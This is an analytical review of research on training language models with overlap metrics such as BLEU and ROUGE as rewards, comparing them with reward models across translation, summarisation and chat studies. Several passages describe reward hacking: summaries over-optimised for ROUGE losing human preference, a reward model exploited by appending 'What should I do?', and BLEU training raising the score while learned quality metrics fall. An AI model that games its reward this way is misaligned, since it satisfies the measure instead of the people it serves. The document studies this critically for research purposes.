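A trained network gives most of its probability to a few words at each point, so it mostly samples those words. Because BLEU is never negative, training raises the probability of every sampled word, good or bad, unless the algorithm subtracts an average from the reward. Words that were already likely therefore become even more likely, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. Other researchers had found that sharpening a language model's probabilities could by itself match the gains from a more elaborate training method, so a peakier network might score better for reasons unrelated to the reward.

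Researchers simulated how far REINFORCE could move a single word choice, using starting probabilities from a real translation network with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. The right token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. After 100,000 updates, the right token had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability had barely moved after a million updates. In the real network, the right token was already in first place about two thirds of the time. In about half of the remaining cases it was fourth or lower, and the simulation suggests that training would hardly help there.

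In full German-to-English translation training by Choshen and colleagues, a BLEU-based reward raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. Giving every translation the same reward raised it by a similar amount. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, call this the most surprising result, and their own experiments contradicted it.

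They distinguished two situations. In one, the network had already learned from the collection of TED talk subtitles they then used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it had learned from a different collection and had to adapt to the talks. The table shows BLEU scores on held-out talks.

| Training | Network already trained on talks | Network new to talks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting network | 34.12 | 20.35 |
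| Same reward for every translation | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five translations weighed against each other | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the references | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward did not improve BLEU in either column, even though it made the network that hadn't been trained on the talks peakier than any other method did, so peakiness alone doesn't explain the gains. When the network had already been trained on the talks, no reward helped much. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that this is why Choshen and colleagues saw so little difference between a real reward and a constant one.

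Subtracting an average from the reward nearly doubled the gain on unfamiliar talks, from 2.3 points to 4.2, because the algorithm could then lower the probability of bad translations as well as raise that of good ones. But supervised training on the reference translations produced a higher BLEU score than any of the reward methods, and a BLEU reward requires those references anyway.

Both sides measured success in BLEU. They disagreed about whether the reward guides what the network learns, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer make a good case that it does when the network still has something to learn. A higher BLEU score would not establish that readers prefer the resulting translations.

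### Picking the best of 2,048 summaries

A simpler way to optimize for a score is best-of-N selection, which requires no further training. A model writes N candidate answers, and a program scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Raising N makes the optimization stronger. Because only the ranking of the candidates matters, researchers can compare ROUGE with a reward model even though the two use different scales.

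In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI compared ROUGE with three reward models as ways to select summaries. A model with 1.3 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and the references were the short "TL;DR" summaries written by the posters. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post, selected the one with the highest score under ROUGE or one of the reward models, and measured how often people preferred it to the reference.

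When ROUGE was used to select the best of N summaries, human preference peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then fell much faster as N grew. Since the average ROUGE score of the selected summaries can only rise with N, this is close to direct evidence that selecting harder for an overlap score can raise the score while lowering quality. It would be reward hacking in the strict sense only if human preference fell below that for a single unselected summary. Stiennon and colleagues make a weaker claim, that optimising ROUGE "doesn't consistently increase quality".

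The test favored ROUGE in one way. The program compared every candidate with the actual reference for that post, whereas a trained policy has to respond to a new prompt without access to the reference. The decline therefore can't be blamed on bland text written to suit many possible references. But the references did limit what ROUGE could achieve. A perfect score would mean copying the poster's summary, which could only tie with it. These summaries weren't hard to beat, since a policy of the same size that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on a reward model beat them 61% of the time.

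ROUGE was also a weak predictor of human preferences even before models were trained to maximize it. When labellers compared two summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. When both summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback, ROUGE matched their choice about 50% of the time, the level expected by chance, while a reward model matched it 62% of the time.

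Selecting from 2,048 candidates sounds extreme, but it moves a model less far than reinforcement learning often does. The KL divergence from the starting model has an exact formula:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048. Stiennon and colleagues' final reinforcement learning policies had moved by 14 and 18. The two sets of distances aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning moves a policy further for the same gain in reward. Still, problems with ROUGE appeared within a range that ordinary training could easily exceed.

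The reward models had limits too, and strongly optimising an earlier version eventually lowered human preference for the summaries. They could also be exploited. On posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories, the smaller reward model scored reference summaries higher with "What should I do?" added at the end about twice as often as without it.

Stiennon and colleagues cite Paulus, Xiong and Socher's *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) as an earlier case of over-optimising ROUGE. They also cite Böhm and colleagues (2019), who learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred the policy trained on that reward to one trained on ROUGE.

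The CNN and Daily Mail summaries used in that line of research made poor references. When Stiennon and colleagues tested them, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. The team then reread the 20 of 143 cases in which labellers had most strongly favoured the article's opening. Thirteen of those references left out a key point, probably because the news sites had written them for readers who had already seen the headline. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article. A policy that matched such a reference would earn ROUGE points for unsupported claims.

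### When BLEU fell and readers didn't mind

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained one set of translation systems on smoothed BLEU and another on BLEURT, a learned reward. BLEURT is a network that uses a translation and a reference to predict the rating a person would give the translation. For each source sentence, the system produced ten candidate translations, and training raised the probability of the one with the highest reward relative to the one with the lowest.

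| Language pair | BLEU at the start | After training on smoothed BLEU | After training on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 |
| Romanian–English | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 |
| Russian–English | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 |
| Japanese–English | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 |

Smoothed BLEU was hard to optimise because the ten candidate translations were often nearly identical. If two differed only in words that weren't in the reference, BLEU scored them the same, so the system couldn't learn from the difference. BLEURT gave such candidates different scores. Training on BLEURT changed the translations much more and lowered the BLEU score on Japanese–English by eight points, whereas reinforcement learning at Google had changed BLEU scores by less than one point.

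Shu and colleagues then asked crowd workers to compare the systems' translations on adequacy (whether the meaning matches), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). For each pair of systems, they used 50 sentences from each of three language pairs, leaving out Romanian. Three workers judged each sentence, and the majority vote decided the result. The figures below are the percentages of sentences each system won and lost against the starting system, pooled across the three language pairs. The rest were ties.

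| Trained on | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed BLEU | 26 won, 16 lost | 21 won, 17 lost | 22 won, 16 lost |
| BLEURT | 24 won, 22 lost | 21 won, 21 lost | 23 won, 17 lost |

Shu and colleagues take this as a clear sign that BLEURT training improves coverage, but the sample is small for that conclusion. The BLEURT-trained system won on about 35 of the 150 sentences (23%) and lost on about 26 (17%), and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. On Japanese–English alone, it won on coverage by 22% to 20% and lost on adequacy by 26% to 29%. A safer conclusion is that the system's BLEU score fell by eight points and readers noticed no clear decline.

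The systems trained on BLEU were also rated better than the paper's case against BLEU would suggest. Those trained on smoothed BLEU have the largest margin in the table, which is on adequacy. This may be partly because most of the workers weren't expected to read the source language, so they judged each translation against the reference, as BLEU does. In direct comparisons between the two kinds of trained system, those trained on BLEURT did slightly better on adequacy (27% to 23%) and coverage (25% to 22%).

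To see what BLEU was missing, Shu and colleagues picked 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than the starting system's version, 10 about as good and 5 worse. Most of the improvements came from words closer in meaning to the reference. They also constructed an example that showed a weakness in BLEURT, in which replacing one wrong surname with another changed the score a lot.

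### What was different then

Before they were trained on BLEU or ROUGE, these systems had learned far less than a chat model has. MIXER's headline network could output only 6,828 different words and had learned only from pairs of news sentences and headlines. Wu and colleagues' network was much stronger, but it could only translate. A present-day model has already learned to write sentences in pretraining, so it doesn't need to learn this from BLEU.

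The references were also different. Most of these experiments gave the program one text to match, such as a subtitle, a headline or a forum user's hasty summary. Developers can now have a strong model write the references.

Training methods have also become more effective. Choshen and colleagues sampled one translation at a time, and their network barely changed. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments on unfamiliar talks, training on the same BLEU reward gained 2.3 points with the simplest method and 6.7 when the algorithm compared five translations with each other, which is closer to what GRPO does. A stronger method gets more out of a good reward, but it is also more likely to exploit the flaws in a bad one. The translation experiments of this period produced no disasters, perhaps partly because their training was too weak to cause one. Stiennon and colleagues could optimize harder by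 raising N, and ROUGE stopped being a reliable reward early in that process.

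## How often does BLEU pick the answer people prefer?

Before training any models, Chang and colleagues checked how often BLEU and people choose the same answer. They took the human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 30,000 votes from the site's first month. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model without training in following instructions.

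Chang and colleagues sampled about 900 Arena votes, excluding ties and any vote where the question or either reply had fewer than 10 words or more than 512 tokens. The Arena data include no reference answers, so they had nine language models each write one for every question. Some models refused some questions, which left 889. Chang and colleagues then scored both replies to each question with BLEU and counted how often the higher-scoring reply was the one the visitor had voted for, which would happen 50% of the time if the choice were random.

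| Way of choosing the better reply | Agreement with the vote |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) | 60.9% |
| Always pick the longer reply | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude-3.7-Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
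| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The last figure is uncertain because the paper gives 77.6% in the section that describes the test but 75.6% in its introduction. The lower figure would put the larger reward model below the smaller one. BLEU with five references is therefore either 3.4 or 1.4 points behind the larger model, or about 30 or 12 of the 889 votes. With this sample size, each percentage in the table has a margin of error of about three points either way. BLEU's nine-point lead over picking the longer reply is much harder to explain by chance.

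No scorer could get close to 100%, because people disagree with each other. On MT-bench, a set of 80 test questions, Zheng and colleagues found that two people who both had a preference agreed 81% of the time. But a scorer could still do better than 77%. On a sample of Arena votes, GPT-4 picked the same reply as the visitor 87% of the time, excluding ties and cases where its choice changed when the two replies swapped places.

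### References, length and subject

The votes stayed the same throughout the test, so the entire gap between 60.9% and 72% is due to the references. With a poor reference, BLEU was less useful than a rule that ignores the words.

Agreement also rose as Chang and colleagues added references, up to five. However, they added them in a fixed order, starting with Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3, with Claude-3.7-Sonnet fourth. Some of the rise may therefore be due to which models wrote the later references. A single reference from Claude or GPT-4o gave agreement within about two points of the five-reference result.

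A strong model can write poor references for BLEU because their length doesn't match that of the replies being scored. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the replies they were compared with, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, BLEU tended to agree with people less often as this mismatch grew (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful differences.

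The brevity penalty probably contributes too. Suppose one reply has 200 words and the other 250. Against a 900-word reference, the penalty multiplies the shorter reply's score by 0.030 and the longer one's by 0.074. The shorter reply wins only if its precision is about 2.5 times as high, so BLEU almost always picks the longer one. Against a 320-word reference, the shorter reply needs precision only 1.4 times as high. This may be another reason why several references help, since BLEU bases the penalty on the reference closest in length to the reply.

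Neither precision nor the brevity penalty reached high agreement with human preferences by itself. Precision favours short, safe fragments, while the penalty depends only on length and gives the same score to all replies longer than the reference.

Chang and colleagues compared subjects using references from Claude and 18,219 votes. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that it does poorly on mathematics because equivalent expressions often look different, as "0.5" and "1/2" do. An equally serious problem is that a long solution with one wrong digit in its last line still matches nearly all of a correct one.

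BLEU has no rule about following instructions, but it can still favor a reply that follows them. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and specified JSON, a structured data format, with two named fields. Both replies said that it was. The one in JSON scored 8.7 out of 100 and the one in ordinary prose scored 2.7, because the reference was also in JSON and shared more text with the first reply.

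ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with the votes about as often as BLEU did when all three used one reference from Claude. ROUGE-L counts exact words and BERTScore uses a trained network, so a good reference seems to matter more than the method of comparison. Chang and colleagues also put BLEU and reward model scores on a common scale and averaged them. The average agreed with people more often than either score alone, perhaps because the reward model doesn't use the reference and so makes different mistakes from BLEU.

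### Why older tests looked worse

Overlap scores did much worse at judging individual texts in earlier work. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied 500 news articles, each with four machine summaries and one human one. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of every summary on a three-point scale. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was in the top quarter of the scale's range and among the best two for its article. They checked how many of each score's top picks were good by this definition.

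| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Share of its "good" picks that people rated good |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 39% |
| BLEU | 0.31 | 41% |
| Reward learned from the ratings | 0.51 | 56% |

The figures for the two overlap scores are even weaker than they look. Ties aside, at most two of an article's five summaries can be good under this definition, so a random pick could be right up to 40% of the time. Böhm and colleagues tested the learned reward on articles outside its training data, and it did better than the overlap scores without using a reference.

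A correlation of 0.3 and an agreement of 74% are on different scales, but a rough conversion is possible. If scores and ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation r, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A metric with a correlation of 0.3 would pick the answer people prefer about 60% of the time, close to the 57% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE on Reddit summaries. Reaching 74% would take a correlation of about 0.69. So there is a real gap between the results, which several differences between the studies could explain.

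The clearest of these differences is in the references. Böhm and colleagues used the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues' labellers liked less than the first three sentences of the article. In the Arena test, too, BLEU's agreement with people's preferences was only about 61% when the references came from the weakest model. Chatbot replies can also be much longer than news summaries, so chance differences in wording are more likely to cancel out. Finally, Chang and colleagues removed ties, which are the hardest pairs to separate, while Böhm and colleagues kept every summary.

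The Arena pairs may also be easier because the two chatbots often differ greatly in ability. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-13B was asked to name three ways that central bank bond purchases affect daily life. It repeated "increasing the money supply" in all three, while the other chatbot gave three separate explanations. Almost any comparison with a sensible reference would favour the second answer. On MT-bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones, and BLEU's agreement probably rises similarly.

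Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that tests of a translation metric depend heavily on which translations they include. Outliers in particular often led researchers to trust a metric too much.

### From agreement to a training reward

Chang and colleagues took BLEU's high agreement with people's preferences as a reason to try it as a reward. That was reasonable grounds for an experiment, but the agreement doesn't show that optimising BLEU is safe.

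In the paper's GRPO training, BLEU ranks eight answers to the same prompt. One policy wrote all eight, so differences between strong and weak chatbots can't make the ranking easier. Suppose, hypothetically, that one answer is clearly better in 60% of the Arena pairs, and that BLEU picks the preferred answer in 85% of those pairs but in only 58% of the closer ones. Its overall accuracy would be 74.2%, even though it would be only slightly better than chance on the close pairs, which are the ones that resemble a GRPO group.

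*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes a related distinction between correctly ranking whole systems and individual outputs. A metric can do well at one and badly at the other. The Arena test compares individual replies, but a scorer would also do well on it if it could only recognise which chatbot was usually better.

Low agreement within a group wouldn't necessarily ruin training. If BLEU orders 57% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are random, it reinforces good answers more often than bad ones over thousands of prompts, and the policy slowly improves. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the policy can learn to exploit them. For example, if BLEU regularly prefers worse answers because they open with a stock phrase, the policy can learn to use that phrase. An agreement rate counts random and systematic mistakes equally, so you can't tell from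 it alone whether a policy can exploit the reward.

BLEU's agreement with human preferences also changes as the policy changes. The Arena votes date from 2023 and compare chatbots that weren't trained with GRPO on BLEU, so the pairs may contain few of the texts that such training would favour. They also include no answers from the Qwen2.5 models that Chang and colleagues later trained. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking using a correlation over the starting policy's own answers, and this test didn't measure that correlation.

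In older experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE's agreement with human labellers fell to chance as the Reddit summaries improved, even though the policy that wrote them had not been trained on ROUGE. When the same team over-optimised an early reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse. Gehrmann connects such failures to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A score that works well on typical texts may fail on rare ones, which optimisation can make common.

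Some evidence suggests that rewards that agree more with people train better models. Böhm and colleagues trained one summariser on ROUGE-L and another on their learned reward, then asked three people to rate both summaries of 20 articles. The learned reward, which had agreed better with people beforehand, produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, against 15% for ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-trained system repeated itself in six of its 20 summaries, and the other system in two. This was a small test of two rewards that differed widely in agreement. When rewards differ less, agreement may be a weak predictor of which will train the better model. Gehrmann cites several studies in which reward models' benchmark scores did not predict the quality of the policies trained on them. Among the five reference sources that Chang and colleagues tried in training, the correlation between agreement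 and the trained model's performance was only 0.34.

A more relevant test would be to sample several answers to each prompt from the policy itself, have people rank them, and compare those rankings with BLEU's. Repeating this test throughout training would show whether agreement declines as the policy learns what BLEU rewards.

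## What happens when BLEU replaces the reward model in training?

Chang and colleagues trained each of three models twice with GRPO, once with BLEU as the reward and once with a reward model, on the same prompts. The prompts came from a pool of 50,000 English examples in Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions with a stored answer to each. Chang's team left out examples with a prompt or answer longer than 512 tokens. People wrote about 45% of the stored answers, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest.

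The starting model then answered every prompt in the pool, and Chang and colleagues kept the 5,000 whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores. For each update, the policy wrote eight answers to each of four prompts, so one pass through the 5,000 prompts took 1,250 updates.

Two of the three starting models were raw pretrained versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, was much weaker at following instructions, so Chang and colleagues first gave it one pass of SFT on the whole pool. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter one from the Arena test.

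They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard with 500 requests each, and WildBench, a set of 1,024 requests from real users. The averages below (out of 100) are based on quality grades that the language model gpt-4.1-mini gave to all the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
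| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU produced 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, it produced a slightly larger gain than the reward model did. Random rewards barely helped one Qwen model and harmed the other, so the gains didn't come from GRPO alone.

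On Qwen2.5-7B, the reward model's lead comes entirely from the 80 questions of MT-Bench, where the model trained with it scored 76.8 and the one trained with BLEU scored 70.8. On the other three benchmarks, BLEU averaged 35.8 and the reward model 35.6. On Qwen2.5-3B, the reward model was ahead on all four, so Chang and colleagues' description of the two as "on par" is generous for the 3B model.

Gaps of about a point probably mean little. When Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B with only the 1,000 hardest prompts, BLEU moved ahead of the reward model, 45.3 to 44.1.

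Training with BLEU was not consistently worse than training with the reward model for creative writing, which had seemed a likely weak spot because good stories differ so much from one another. On WildBench's creative tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model. With BLEU, the smaller Qwen model scored three points lower than with the reward model, and Llama scored three points higher.

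### Easy prompts and long references

Chang and colleagues also tested variations of the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,000 prompts for each. Some variations removed most or all of the benefit.

| BLEU training on 1,000 prompts | Average |
|---|---|
| Hardest prompts, Tülu 3 references | 45.3 |
| Random prompts | 40.7 |
| Medium prompts | 38.8 |
| Easiest prompts | 33.4 |
| Hardest prompts, references from o4-mini | 42.9 |
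| Hardest prompts, references from Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Hardest prompts, references from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| Hardest prompts, references from DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Hardest prompts, references from Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.6 |
| Hardest prompts, five references each | 44.2 |

The paper claims that training with BLEU improves on the starting model at every level of prompt difficulty, but the model trained on the easiest prompts scored 33.4, below the starting model's 34.3.

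The way GRPO compares answers may explain why prompt difficulty matters so much, though nobody has tested this. When the model already handles a prompt well, its eight answers may be about equally good, and normalisation then magnifies chance differences in wording. On a hard prompt, some attempts fail outright. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for four headlines about bio-energy, and the untrained Qwen model wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean mixed in. BLEU can easily distinguish an answer like that from four headlines.

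Training with Gemini's references achieved almost nothing. This was hard to predict from the Arena test, where BLEU agreed with the votes almost as often with a Gemini reference as with a Claude one. Length may be the cause here too. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens over the pool, but the policy could write at most 512 during training. With a 670-token reference, the brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 512-token answer by 0.73 and that of a 256-token answer by 0.20. The policy may therefore have learned mainly to use all 512 tokens. Its score on the older Arena-Hard set fell from 16.2 to 10.1, while its WildBench score rose from 51.8 to 61.8.

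Combining BLEU with the reward model had helped in the Arena test but not in training. The combination scored 43.9, no better than the reward model alone (44.1) and slightly worse than BLEU alone (45.3). Training on BERTScore with five references gave 44.2. Making the policy write out its reasoning before each answer lowered the BLEU-trained policy's score to 38.6.

### Imitation by another route?

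BLEU needs a reference for every prompt, and a developer who has references can train on them directly with SFT. In Chang and colleagues' main comparison, SFT made a single pass through the data, so it made far fewer updates than GRPO. When both methods made 1,250 updates, SFT scored 1.2 points higher than BLEU on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.9 points higher on Qwen2.5-3B, and the two were level on Llama. By this measure, BLEU training had no advantage over SFT, which also takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate eight answers to every prompt.

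Matching the number of updates doesn't make the comparison perfectly fair. SFT went through each reference eight or nine times, while GRPO used each one once, to score eight attempts. Chang and colleagues argue that the two methods work too differently for any strictly fair comparison. SFT can teach the model wording it would never have produced, while GRPO only selects from the policy's own answers.

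The resulting models differ in style. With Qwen2.5-7B, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text appeared in 48% of answers after one pass of SFT, 71% after BLEU training and 91% after training on the reward model. BLEU training therefore didn't simply reproduce the style that SFT teaches.

In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained IBM models, which take speech as input and write text, to answer questions about audiobook recordings and to translate spoken English into German. Their main method was GRPO with BLEU as the reward. They also tried a hybrid of GRPO and SFT, in which they replaced one of the eight answers in each group with the reference itself. The reference has a BLEU of 1, so GRPO reinforces it every time, much as SFT would. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the hybrid raised BLEU on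 translation but lowered it on question answering. Elmakies and colleagues suggest that the direct examples made training less stable on question answering because that task was new to the model.

Without the hybrid, BLEU training beat SFT on both tasks at both model sizes. On question answering, the smaller model reached a BLEU of 44.9, against 40.9 with SFT, and spending a comparable amount of compute on SFT helped very little. Chang and colleagues used different tests and got what looks like the opposite result. Elmakies and colleagues had no person or LLM judge compare the answers. They measured only similarity to the references, using BLEU, ROUGE and related metrics, which gave a policy trained on BLEU an advantage.

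Jiang and colleagues found another hint that reinforcement learning differs from copying. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVRR, their keyword reward, then used SFT to train a fresh copy of the original model on the RLVRR model's answers. That copy averaged 29.2 on five instruction-following benchmarks, while a copy trained on the original references, written by GPT-4o-mini, averaged 26.7. This is probably because the RLVRR model's answers were closer to what Qwen2.5-3B would write anyway and therefore easier to learn from. Jiang and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a model trained on BLEU.

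### A comparison that BLEU loses

In January 2026, Jiang and colleagues published a comparison of their own reward with several others, including BLEU. They trained with GRPO, using groups of eight responses, on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from a larger collection. Answers from GPT-4o-mini served as references.

The full version of RLVRR uses three references per prompt, and its keyword score takes the best match for each key point. For the style score, GPT-4o-mini writes three to six checks before training and gives each one a weight.

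They also tested a method from *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) that uses the policy itself as the scorer. The policy writes some reasoning and then an answer. A program replaces the answer with the reference and computes the probability that the policy gives each token of the reference. The reward is how much the reasoning raises the average of these probabilities compared with no reasoning, or zero if it lowers the average.

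Yu and colleagues take the ordinary average of the reference's token probabilities because a geometric mean, which BLEU uses for its precisions, is too sensitive to one unlikely word. If a three-token reference has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 increases the geometric mean from 0.18 to 0.32 but the ordinary average only from 0.54 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues also drop prompts on which all the attempts earn nearly the same reward, since GRPO can learn little from them.

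RLPR was designed for questions with short answers. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6, slightly above the 52.6 from training with a rule-based answer checker. Jiang and colleagues applied RLPR to open-ended requests. The table shows their average scores over five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training on 10,000 prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
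|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO, checklist marked by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |

Apart from the random control, BLEU came last on every model. Its average score was about five points below the reward model's, but this understates the gap because the averages mix MT-Bench ratings from 1 to 10 with percentages on the other four benchmarks. Without MT-Bench, the reward model leads by 6.1 points on Qwen2.5-3B and 7.0 on Qwen2.5-7B.

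Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unlike the Qwen models here, had already completed its developer's full chat training. Training with BLEU left it slightly worse overall. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 34.3% to 39.6%, but its accuracy on IFEval, which uses rules to check whether answers obey explicit instructions, fell from 76.8% to 69.2%.

The checklist reward, in which a language model marks each answer against criteria written for that prompt, did about as well as the reward model. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a stronger result in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, where a similar method was the only one of those compared on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to help on all five benchmarks.

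A reward that only counts words can still outperform BLEU. When Jiang and colleagues removed the style checks from RLVRR, leaving only a fixed rule for counting keywords, Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.3, half a point below the reward model and 4.5 points above BLEU. Extra references don't explain the lead over BLEU, since the full method lost only 0.4 points when limited to one reference. The choice of words seems to matter more. With the style checks on, keywords picked at random gave 27.0, compared with 31.1 for those picked by GPT-4o-mini. BLEU treats all matches of the same length alike, whereas RLVRR uses a language model to decide beforehand which words are important, so RLVRR isn't purely mechanical.

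### Why the results disagree

The two teams used different benchmarks, but both included the older Arena-Hard set, with gpt-4.1-mini as the judge and the same early version of GPT-4 as the opponent. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 8.9 |
| BLEU | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| Reward model | 29.8 | 53.5 |
| SFT | 22.1 (one pass), 31.4 (1,250 updates) | 53.2 |

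The disagreement appears on this shared benchmark too, so the choice of benchmarks can't fully explain it. BLEU training gained 35 points for Jiang and colleagues, but the reward model and SFT gained even more. For Chang and colleagues, BLEU training gained only 13 points. The same untrained model also scored 16.2 in one study and 8.9 in the other, so the test settings must have differed.

The choice of prompts is the best-supported explanation. Jiang and colleagues picked prompts at random, whereas Chang and colleagues select hard ones as part of their method. In Chang and colleagues' tests, switching from hard to random prompts lowered the result of training with BLEU by 4.6 points. They didn't try random prompts with the reward model, but they did use it to train on the prompts where the starting model's answers had the lowest reward-model scores. That made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-7B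 (45.8 instead of 45.9), but on Llama it lowered the average from 31.6 to 27.8, below the starting model's. Nobody has repeated Jiang and colleagues' comparison with hard prompts.

The references also differed. Chang and colleagues' Tülu 3 references were never longer than 512 tokens, while the extra ones GPT-4o-mini wrote for RLVRR averaged 652, nearly as long as the Gemini references that worked badly for Chang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues let the policy write up to 1,024 tokens, so its answers could match that average. Long references may still make BLEU noisier, but neither team tested this with GPT-4o-mini's answers.

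Jiang and colleagues also used a newer reward model, which ranked first on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, in September 2025. Chang and colleagues' reward model had ranked 11th. A better reward model would widen the gap with BLEU, but it can't explain why BLEU also did worse than SFT, which doesn't use a reward model. Jiang and colleagues' SFT may have been more thorough, with three passes through the data at four times Chang and colleagues' learning rate (the size of each update).

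Finally, the policy trained on BLEU may have had too little training, though this explanation is also untested. Jiang and colleagues' 10,000 prompts with eight answers each make at most 625 batches of 128, while Chang and colleagues trained for 1,250 updates at twice the learning rate. A noisy reward needs many updates for its errors to cancel out, so a short run could hurt a policy trained on BLEU more than one trained on a reward model.

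Each team designed one of the competing methods, and each team's method did well in its own study. But Jiang and colleagues averaged three training runs, and the gaps they found are large. The two sets of results can both hold if BLEU can rival a reward model of this size only when the prompts are hard and the references are of moderate length.

### BLEU in translation again

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested BLEU as a reward in machine translation, its original field. In *MT-R1-Zero*, they used GRPO and about 13,000 examples to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to translate between Chinese and English. They compared BLEU with COMETKiwi, a network trained on human ratings of translations. COMETKiwi scores a translation from the source sentence alone, so it plays the part of a reward model. They used a third metric, XCOMET, only for testing. It is also a trained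 network, but it uses the reference translation as well.

| Qwen2.5-7B, Chinese to English | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| Trained on BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| Trained on COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Trained on the sum of both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

Training on BLEU raised BLEU by five points and lowered both learned metrics by about three. If those metrics measure quality accurately, the translations got worse as the reward rose, as happens in reward hacking. Feng and colleagues say BLEU encouraged literal translations. However, they did not use human raters, and XCOMET and COMETKiwi may share some biases.

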